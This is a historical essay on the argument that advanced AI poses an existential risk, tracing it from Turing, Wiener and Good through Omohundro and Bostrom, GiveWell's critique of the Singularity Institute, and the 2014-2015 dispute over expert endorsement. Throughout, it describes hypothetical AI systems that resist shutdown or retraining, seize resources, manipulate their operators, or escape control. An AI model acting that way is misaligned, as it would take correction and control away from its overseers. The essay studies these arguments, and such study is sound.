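# Early support for AI risk research and the growth of expert endorsement

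## What early advocates claimed and what counts as expert endorsement

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The term excludes other harms from AI, such as fraud or lost jobs. A few mathematicians raised the possibility in the 1950s and 1960s, and some small organisations took it up from 2000 onwards. For years, critics argued against funding these organisations, saying that the people who built AI did not share their worry. Many leading AI researchers now endorse some form of the claim that AI poses this risk, though they disagree about how probable the danger is and what to do about it.

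### The argument in three steps

The argument starts with the fact that machines already beat people at particular tasks. Its proponents see no reason in principle why a machine could not beat people at nearly all tasks, including designing better machines. Next, a machine pursues whatever objective its design or training gave it, which may differ from what people want, if only because people describe their wishes badly. Finally, if a system is more capable than its supervisors and would be less likely to achieve its goal if they switched it off or rewrote it, they may be unable to do so.

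The argument does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious. Each step is stated only as a possibility, and a sceptic can reject any of them. Someone who thinks such machines are centuries away may accept the rest of the argument but see no urgency in it. Others expect an intelligent machine to have good sense, or trust that people could switch it off.

### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, described the outcome but gave little of the reasoning behind it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon outstrip human powers and wrote, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

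Writers often credit that line to the wrong lecture. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a blog post listing eminent people who believe in AI risk, attributes it to "Can Digital Machines Think?", a misquotation of "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC first broadcast on 15 May 1951. The 2012 timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by lukeprog (Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute), gives the correct source. Jack Copeland's introduction to the text of that lecture says Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studios, but *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* lists it only as another lecture of 1951, separate from the broadcasts. Typescripts of both talks survive, but no recording of Turing's voice does.

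The mix-up matters a little because the two talks make different points. In "Can Digital Computers Think?" Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he stressed that they would still feel humbled. He described machines taking over only in the "heretical" talk, which also teases intellectuals who fear for their jobs and borrows its ending from Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. Historians still argue about how much of that talk was a joke. Turing did not ask anyone to act on the prospect of a machine takeover.

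Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a serious warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. Checkers programs of the day could outplay their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He worried most about speed, because operators who cannot keep up with a machine may not know when to turn it off. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules could win on points at the cost of the country. Wiener concluded that operators who cannot intervene had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. He expected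 the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time, so his warning about goals and correction does not depend on superhuman intelligence.

The step about ability comes mostly from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it humanity's last necessary invention, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing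 we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good nearly always omit both the opening and this condition, as Alexander's post does.

Good grew more worried with age. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, he explained why cutting the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. In 1998 he wrote an autobiographical note for an award ceremony, though nobody read it aloud there. In it he said he now suspected that "survival" in his old opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. Barrat found the note after Good's death.

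Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, put the step about correction in general form. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm, using the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess. The ten-minute version, preserved as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, goes roughly like this. The robot will resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will protect its current goal, because it would play less chess with a new one. It will also try to get more energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal, including chess, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts in the process.

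Omohundro's argument rests on a theorem from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its money. Expected utility theory holds that an agent avoids every such trap only if it acts as though it were maximising the average value, by its own standards, of the outcomes it might bring about. Omohundro inferred that a machine able to rewrite itself would repair its inconsistencies and come to behave this way. This inference is the argument's weak point. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, observe that humans are intelligent even though they do not obviously maximise anything, and leave open whether advanced AI would. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that he had expected early audiences to say "let's figure out how to design safe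 systems", but that some people stood up red in the face and screamed.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the terms that remained in use. His orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which counters the hope that a more intelligent machine would also be kinder. He called Omohundro's drives "instrumental convergence". He also devised the paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory because its only goal is to make more paperclips. Asking it to make a million paperclips and then shut down safely would not solve the problem. As Burden et al. explain, the machine can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep counting with all the resources it can seize.

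Writing an off switch into the machine's goal creates a similar problem. According to later work by Nate Soares and colleagues, described by Burden et al., a machine that values shutdown too little resists it, and one that values it too much provokes people into pressing the button. These arguments about idealised agents show that a simple fix can fail in theory, but they don't establish how likely disaster is in any real system.

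### The first organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute first aimed to build safe advanced AI itself, and only later turned to the dangers of AI built by others. It sold its name in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, so some histories date the change to 2012.

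*SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a donor's review of the institute's tax filings, has no information for 2000 and 2001 and shows grants to Yudkowsky for AI research in the years that followed. In 2007 most of the donations came from three people: Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. This surprised the reviewer, who had expected a broad base of small donors. In a February interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute reported four full-time employees, with salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, and total expenses of around $500,000 a year.

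Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, a technology author, had just given the university more than £70 million, and according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, a small part of that funded a few people for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) counts three early salaried researchers besides the director. Sandberg was one of them, and he warns that his history is biased and incomplete.

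AI was at first a side interest at the Future of Humanity Institute. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes an early agenda mostly about the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg says this was because money was short and the staff had to write papers that ordinary academics would recognise. AI safety became a major focus only around 2010, after the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing outgrew the rest and started to become *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It closed on 16 April 2024, as 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* reported, after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

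For most of the 2000s, the organised effort to argue that AI posed a risk involved fewer people than a typical university department, and some of them were working on other things. It is therefore hard to tell how many of the AI researchers who were silent in those years had rejected the argument and how many had never heard it.

### What an expert might be endorsing

"Experts agree with us" can mean that experts think the risk is real, that work on it should start now, that a particular organisation has the right approach, or that AI development should slow down. People have held these views in nearly every combination. In 1965, Good saw a control problem but wanted the machine sooner. In 1998, he feared extinction but thought it was impossible to slow down. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and that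 a culture hoping to survive had little choice but to hurry to develop them. lukeprog includes this passage in his timeline. People can also accept the danger but doubt those working on it. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, for example, directed his 2012 critique at the Singularity Institute in particular.

An endorsement, then, is an on-record statement by an AI researcher that goes beyond "this could happen" and says what the risk warrants. It comes in three grades:

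- First grade: AI risk deserves research.
- Second grade: AI risk deserves high public priority.
- Third grade: AI risk justifies slowing development.

Neither praise for an organisation nor a prediction alone receives a grade, so Turing does not count as an endorser. Good's 1970 call for an association would qualify for the first grade if a statistician of that period counts as an AI researcher. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, qualifies more clearly. On his website, as Alexander quotes it, Russell argued that AI is likely to succeed, that unconstrained success brings huge risks and huge benefits, and that the question is what people can do now to improve the odds. He gave no probability and did not ask anyone to slow down.

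### Who is an expert

An AI researcher is someone who publishes in peer-reviewed AI venues or does comparable technical work in industry, whether or not they study risk. An AI safety researcher is someone who studies the dangers of AI systems or works to reduce them. The two groups overlap, and neither is ideally placed to judge AI risk.

People who build AI know what the systems can do and where they fail, but they may never have thought much about what a far more capable system would do with the wrong goal. Their experience bears most directly on the step in the argument about ability, and even there it has limits. Good (1962) recalled that when Turing wrote about thinking machines, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible, reasoning from the computers they had. Wiener was more careful. He passed on his friends' estimate that machines would play master chess in 10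 to 25 years, but declined to make one himself because he was no chess expert. Experience building AI is even less relevant to whether development should slow, which depends on governments and competitors as much as on software.

Hardly anyone spends a career on a danger they consider imaginary, so a poll of AI safety researchers would find widespread concern even if the arguments were poor. But excluding all of them would bias the poll toward skepticism. Omohundro, for example, did respected work in machine vision before he took up AI risk. A rule that excludes anyone who works on the risk would stop counting him as an expert once the argument had persuaded him to act on it, while still counting his unpersuaded colleagues.

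Alexander tried to avoid this problem by selecting for credentials. He included only full professors at good schools with many highly cited papers, or well-respected scientists at big companies, and he required several strong statements from each. This answers the complaint, common in the press at the time, that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried. But he was less strict about what the statements had to say, and he accepted belief in a near-term singularity, the point at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human understanding, even from people who saw no danger in it. He therefore included Moravec, who welcomed robots as humanity's heirs.

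A list of names also doesn't show what share of the field agrees. A field could include twelve eminent believers whether or not most of its researchers agreed with them. Expert consensus means that a large majority of the relevant researchers agree on one specific claim, and only a systematic count can establish it. Even a count can mislead if people who take advanced AI seriously are more likely to respond. Alexander raised this worry about a survey he cited to support his own argument.

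Main events, 1951 to 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing gives "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" |
| 1960 | Wiener publishes his warning in *Science* |
| 1965 | Good describes the intelligence explosion |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2008 | Omohundro publishes his paper on AI drives |
| 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his critique of the Singularity Institute |
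| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds its Puerto Rico conference |
| 2016 | AI Impacts runs its first Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |
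| 2025 | The first International AI Safety Report appears |
| 2026 | The second International AI Safety Report appears |

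## What donors, critics and researchers wrote before 2013

Much of the surviving evidence of expert support from these years comes from GiveWell's attempt to decide whether to recommend the Singularity Institute (SI) to donors. People kept asking about SI, and Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, returned to the question over two years. He published interview notes, emails and finally a long critique, and SI's staff replied publicly. Both sides wrote before they knew how expert opinion would change, so their documents are better evidence of the early argument than later memories.

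### A blog post and its comments, 2010

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post named after SI's conference, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides. He thought managing them deserved serious discussion and it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He also wrote that SI was not a strong opportunity for a donor. He admitted that his knowledge of the matter came from two blogs and a conversation with SI's president, Michael Vassar. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether he still held these views, he said yes.

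The argument about money began in the comments, where Paul Crowley asked how any charity that helps people alive today could compete with one that made human extinction even slightly less likely. Karnofsky accepted the point taken literally, but thought it fell far short of showing that people should give to the charities that existed. He had heard many proposals for reducing such risks directly and wasn't convinced that any of them would help more than ordinary good works do. It bothered him that the arguments would have sounded just as good whatever the facts were and whoever was on the staff.

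Nick Beckstead, another commenter, compared the donor to a voter. In some American swing states, a single vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks voting is foolish because the chance is so small. If a donation had the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would lower the risk by an average of one in a billion, which with seven billion people alive is worth about seven lives.

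Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't trouble him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He objected to "Pascal's mugging", a term from a thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which a stranger threatens vast harm unless you hand over your money. If you decide by multiplying the harm by its probability, the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh your doubts. Karnofsky used the term for any case in which he had no idea of the probability, except that it seemed very low, and the argument depended entirely on the size of the imagined stakes.

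Beckstead answered that a person can decline to name a probability and still be sure it is above some minimum. He couldn't say how likely the copper market was to boom in thirty years, but he would put the chance at one in a thousand or more. Karnofsky said he could set no such minimum for the chance that SI would succeed. By then they were discussing different probabilities, since Beckstead's minimum applied mainly to the risks themselves. A donor needs to estimate both, because a high risk doesn't make the charity likely to succeed.

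### The interview of February 2011

Karnofsky next interviewed Jasen Murray and others at SI. He told them that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that "unfriendly" AI, SI's name for advanced AI with the wrong goals, could end humanity, and that "friendly" AI would be astronomically beneficial if someone could build it first. His intuition was that SI's work would not help bring this about. But he knew little about AI, so he gave his intuition little weight and looked at what better-informed people did. The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore SI's arguments. The people he knew personally who seemed best placed to judge the arguments disagreed with SI in much the same way he did. Many impressive people spoke at the Singularity Summit, but few of them endorsed SI's mission or its ability to carry it out.

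SI answered that some impressive people did endorse it, and named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as the two biggest. Thiel, an investor, had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that SI took in over the previous year. Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to SI's ideas and had found none. SI named no AI researcher who agreed with it, though it mentioned that Google had hired a friend of its community to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

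Karnofsky would have accepted other signs of ability, such as patents, publications or products that people would pay for. SI's publications were in philosophy, and he doubted their relevance. He suggested that a team with real insight into AGI should be able to sell something harmless along the way, perhaps a speech recognition or translation program. SI feared that any knowledge useful for building AGI would help people who were careless about its goals. That was a coherent reason for secrecy, but the secrecy left outsiders with very little to check.

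SI also said that it had no immediate plans for more money, although a project to build friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. It agreed with Karnofsky about Pascal's mugging. Its staff said they did not make that argument themselves, although other people might make it on SI's behalf.

### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky thought that Tallinn might change his mind. The two spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, emailed until late June, and released an edited transcript of the call with the emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call.

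Tallinn thought SI's main contribution was pointing out the problem, because the AI developers he talked to weren't necessarily aware of it. He said that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This is the nearest thing to an endorsement by a working AI researcher in GiveWell's inquiry. Karnofsky heard it second-hand, and in the quoted remark Looks praised Yudkowsky's judgement without saying what response the risk warranted.

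Karnofsky said that designing safety tools so early was a bit like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and that a terminally ill patient looks for a cure even when the timing is poor. He compared the situation to trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei said that there might be no bomb, or one quite different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might set it off. Karnofsky imagined a bomb with nobody present who understood bombs and a bomb squad that might or might not be on its way. He thought that amateurs there should spend their energy elsewhere.

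Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance that AGI would come within the next two decades, and Karnofsky found the figure reasonable. But Karnofsky expected that people would build many powerful specialised systems first, and that people working with those tools would quickly redo and surpass whatever the Singularity Institute had done.

Most of the emails concern an idea that became central to his later critique. Karnofsky sketched a program that takes a user's goal, runs through possible actions, predicts the result of each from a fixed body of data, scores the results and reports the best action, but does not carry it out. Tallinn replied that anyone could wrap such a predictor in a trivial "master" program that did. The master program might repeatedly query the predictor for the data packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send them. Karnofsky agreed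 that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to seize power. He argued that research on friendly AI would not help with this, because a greedy user would ignore it and a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people would not need it.

Tallinn finally restated Karnofsky's position as requiring near certainty that the first AGI would be this kind of predictor, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind. He put the probability of the combination at less than 10% simply because it contained so many "ands". Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his view but was close enough for the time being. He suggested that they disagreed mostly about philosophy and how people would behave, and hardly at all about computer science. If he was right, AI researchers had less special authority on the dispute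 than his own approach implied. A month earlier, he had told Tallinn that he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the arguments, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better".

### The critique of May 2012

A year later, Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He posted the critique on Less Wrong, the forum where SI's supporters gathered. He had previously deferred to people who knew more about AI, but after many conversations he decided that his objections were more than a layman's misunderstandings and that SI had published no clear answer to them. Muehlhauser, who ran SI, read a draft and told him he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered by SI in clear writing.

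Karnofsky first objected that SI's plan would probably fail even if SI carried it out well. He imagined that SI had built a superhuman AI with a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if SI then switched the AI on. He borrowed a comparison to cryptography from Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter. Even with decades of practice, cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find that the proof was wrong or relied on a poor definition of security.

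Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered this and the tool argument in June. He agreed that the problem was hard and that most goals that look good at first glance would kill everyone. He wrote that a proof of stability was only a minimum and that most of the safety had to come from proving the right thing. He then asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred such people would miss something, since human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so. Neither man had much support for a number. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90%, and Yudkowsky's point that the difficulty is finite leaves open whether people could overcome it in time.

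### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's second objection was that SI ignored a safer way to build AI, as a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which is better than he is at planning a route. It scores several routes and displays the best, and he can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent both work out which action would best achieve some aim, given their data, but the tool only displays the answer, while the agent acts on it. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that practically all existing software could run as a tool. In his view, a tool with general intelligence would have no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use it to study safety by experiment before they built any agent.

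He complained that SI simply assumed AGI would be an agent. SI's supporters had referred him to Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) for the basics and to Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives. Muehlhauser and Salamon took the assumption for granted, and Omohundro included goals in his definition of artificial intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to program. Karnofsky's sketch loops over all possible actions, which no real program could do. Even for a Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check the result of any sequence of moves, researchers took thirty years to find a method that always needs 20 moves or fewer. A general planner would need a cleverer way to search, so its answers would depend partly on the user's goal and partly on which plans its search method could easily generate. People often couldn't check the result. If the machine proposed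 a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted.

A programmer might therefore tell the machine to prefer plans that people understand and that turn out as predicted. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show what could result. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him, with 99.999% reliability, that he will soon die of it. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The patient understood the prediction, and it was accurate.

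In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the question more precise using AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, developed by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. He proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best plan, print it and answer questions about its effects, but have no means of carrying it out. People would inspect the plan, adjust the goal until the plan looked safe, and automate more only after repeated success. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs. It adds up the forecasts of a huge collection of programs, and nobody could tell which parts of those programs stand for things such as people or atoms. A programmer could tell it to maximise a reward signal but had no way to give it a goal about the outside world, which Yudkowsky called an unsolved problem.

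He also disputed that software normally takes the form of tools. Cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the driver, factory robots move parts, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overestimate how much software gives advice, because advice is the part they see. He wrote that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and Demis Hassabis, who was then running a young AI company, had not thought of tool AI as the obvious answer either. A commenter objected that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins both thought tool AI was the most likely approach. Karnofsky himself had noticed that Shane Legg, another AI researcher, seemed to have something similar in mind in an old discussion on Yudkowsky's blog.

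Yudkowsky's examples show that a powerful tool would need careful design, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent, and he conceded that a planner of this kind might be the best solution. He thought the same specialists should work on both tools and agents because tools, too, would need careful design. Karnofsky's criticism of SI's published work stands, because he had found almost nothing in it about tools and Yudkowsky's reply largely explained the omission.

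In July, Muehlhauser (2012) added in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that agents are more powerful than tools, so people have reasons to build them. Even if six careful teams stuck to tools, a seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had already addressed a version of this argument. He wrote that a team reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would hardly slow down to apply the Singularity Institute's theory, so the world would need security measures against that team.

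### "Lack of impressive endorsements"

Karnofsky's third objection was that SI's theory mattered only if events took one particular course. He put the chance that "friendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant at more than 90%. He also criticised SI as an organisation. He thought its claims had such enormous implications that it should have won more impressive endorsements if it had argued them well.

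People had again pointed Karnofsky to Thiel, and also to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer on the singularity. He had found no statement on record from either man supporting SI's specific views, and after watching them speak at Singularity Summits he suspected that they disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to believe that faster innovation was good in general, which fits badly with the view that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky agreed with both of them. He guessed that they supported SI for the sake of the Summit, or to raise interest in ambitious technology. He said his view would shift "somewhat" if the two men clearly endorsed SI's arguments and the importance of its theory.

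For Karnofsky, a researcher's support counted in SI's favour only if the researcher agreed with SI's own reasoning and thought its theory important. A researcher who said only that AI risk deserved study would have been repeating what Karnofsky himself wrote in 2010.

Muehlhauser conceded the complaint that SI had few endorsements. Its donation page had three from celebrities, but he was more impressed that the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig spent several pages on AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Yudkowsky put the coverage at three and a half pages. The coverage is good evidence that two eminent researchers considered the question worth a student's time, though textbooks also cover ideas that their authors doubt. Muehlhauser said that, as far as he knew, SI had few endorsements because it hadn't tried very hard to get them. So in 2012 nobody could tell from SI's short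 list how many researchers would have refused to endorse it.

Karnofsky said he would read up to 50,000 words of official reply from SI, and would reconsider his view if SI won better endorsements or achieved more. Muehlhauser named three texts as the official reply, 13,940 words in all, which described SI's job broadly as maintaining experts on every side of the problem. Karnofsky answered in the comments that the broader the mission, the more impressive the team should be. One reader asked him what sort of organisation would meet his standards, and how likely it was to appear within five or ten years if SI's donors put their money aside.

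### Why most researchers stayed silent

GiveWell's documents record what a few people thought of SI, but they contain little from the many AI researchers who never mentioned it. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment for *New Scientist*, David Krueger described the field as he had found it about ten years earlier. By 2012, several cycles of hype had come to nothing. Most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as autonomous driving. Disappointed funders had also cut their support after the slumps of the 1970s and late 1980s, which the field calls AI winters. A researcher who speculated in public about superhuman machines risked sounding like the people whose promises had failed.

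Krueger did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He had heard the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, and he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying about it. After a decade among them he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. When outsiders raised the worry again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their ideas science fiction, though in his experience many researchers didn't know the arguments themselves.

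Krueger described his own experience, and did so after coming to believe in the danger, so he may have made his colleagues' reasons sound weaker than they were. But Tallinn reported much the same at the time. Most developers of specialised AI he met were unaware of the safety problem, and those who knew of it had often learned about it, directly or indirectly, from SI. Muehlhauser also wrote in 2012 that the cause reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion, and concerned a future too distant for most of them to care about.

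Hardly anyone worked on AI risk as a job, either. Tallinn put the number of research groups that took safety seriously at between two and five, depending on how one counted. Muehlhauser said that SI had to find people who were clever enough for the research and willing to accept a charity's salary and give up a university career. Ordinary AI researchers got no credit for settling the question either way, so they had little reason to publish a response to SI's argument, whether they found it weak or persuasive.

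Academics could be drawn into the discussion when someone presented the question in a familiar form. After the philosopher David Chalmers published an article on the singularity, a symposium on it attracted 26 contributions. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* to those that engaged with his argument in detail. Because the symposium was a debate about a philosopher's paper, it does not show what most people who built AI systems thought.

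### Whether to fund the work before experts agree

Muehlhauser argued for funding research immediately, because it could make a good outcome more likely and hardly anyone was doing it. The hard mathematical parts might take a long time, while companies had strong incentives to build AI and weak ones to consider the risks to everyone else. The transition to advanced AI might also be sudden, even without an intelligence explosion. If computers became powerful enough long before anyone found the right program, whoever found it could immediately copy it onto billions of machines.

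A donor who waited for experts to agree might therefore wait until the work was too late to be useful. Yudkowsky added, in the comments on Muehlhauser's reply, that a claim isn't less likely to be true because it has large consequences. According to standard physics, carbon dioxide should warm the atmosphere, and the cost of acting on global warming doesn't make that less likely. He thought people should look for decisive evidence when it is easy to get, and otherwise act on the best ordinary extrapolation.

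The shortage of workers is the best documented of these reasons, and nobody in the exchange disputed it. But Karnofsky pointed out that an organisation isn't necessarily a good one to support just because it is the only one working on a cause. The argument that preparation takes a long time is harder to judge. Karnofsky accepted that AGI might come within twenty years, but he expected better tools to arrive first and make SI's theory obsolete. Neither side had evidence about which would come first. Muehlhauser replied that SI wanted to train experts who could tell which research would stay useful, so that its value did not depend on one theory. That answers part of the objection, but it makes SI's success even harder to measure.

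The strongest argument against funding SI was its lack of feedback. Unlike a charity that can count the bed nets it hands out, a group preparing for a machine thirty years away can be wrong for decades without noticing. Karnofsky wanted endorsements and saleable products partly because they would let other people test SI's judgement. He also pointed to the theft of $118,803 from SI in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Muehlhauser replied that SI had won court judgments against two former employees and tightened its controls. In a comment under Karnofsky's critique, he listed improvements made since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping. SI had gone eleven years without these. When a colleague suggested that they had needed more money than SI used to have, Muehlhauser disagreed and said that many of them came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

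Karnofsky's warning about untested theory holds up in part. The comparison with cryptography gives a good reason to distrust a plan that must work the first time. He also argued that SI's work, if it had any effect, would make extinction more likely, because SI encouraged people to build agents, though he thought it far more likely that SI would have no effect. His argument assumes that tools are feasible and much safer than agents, which he had not established.

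The objection to reasoning from tiny probabilities does not apply to SI's official position, since its staff rejected such reasoning in 2011 and Tallinn's estimates of the danger were double-digit percentages. It does apply to supporters who told Karnofsky that SI deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff mediocre, and to a donor who is confident of the danger but has no idea whether SI can reduce it.

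AI researchers could have told a donor whether tool AI was feasible or whether AIXI was a sensible model, but their field gave them no special knowledge of whether SI kept proper accounts. In 2012, years before he reversed much of his view of AI, Karnofsky considered reducing extinction risks a fairly promising cause. He advised committed donors to put their money in a fund reserved for such risks until a better organisation came along. Muehlhauser thought repairing SI would be easier than starting again, because SI already had donors, staff and experience. He admitted that SI also had a bad reputation, which a new organisation would not have.

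## The dispute over which researchers were worried, 2014 to 2017

In the spring of 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the release of the science fiction film *Transcendence* to write about real AI. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in The Independent, they argued that no physical law prevents machines from computing better than brains do, and that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would simply promise to leave the lights on, yet people were treating AI more or less that way. They found little serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, including MIRI.

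According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, the article Stephen Hawking co-wrote got everyone's attention once CNBC ran the headline "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking". The headline did not name the only author who worked on AI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published a few months later, argued at length that a machine more capable than people might be impossible to correct, and that preparation should start early. Many AI researchers dismissed it as philosophy. In October Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Bill Gates told Reddit users in January 2015 that he was concerned too. From then on, newspaper coverage of the worry usually featured Hawking, Musk and Gates, none of whom did AI research.

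Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI by then, complained in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that the public misunderstood the argument. He and Bostrom expected advanced AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted research to begin because they thought the work might take several decades, as managing climate change does. They did not expect a machine to "wake up" and turn malicious. He allowed that the problem might prove easier than the pessimists thought, as the damage to the ozone layer had.

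### "Genuine" researchers

Popular Science replied almost at once with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Its writer declared that "genuine" AI researchers, the people who struggle to make systems work at all, were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. He had interviewed Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of a start-up called Vicarious. He said he had picked them for their experience, not their opinions. LeCun and Bengio's views deserved weight because they were pioneers of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which was then transforming the field, but four people, two of them from the same company, are a small sample of the profession.

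Andrew Ng, founder of the Google Brain project and by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known comment when he compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In May 2015 the technology writer Ramez Naam included Ng and LeCun in a short list of unworried experts in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, published on Marginal Revolution. He added Michael Littman of Brown University, who worried that trading algorithms could crash the economy but thought it unrealistic to dread computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". He also quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who said that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy.

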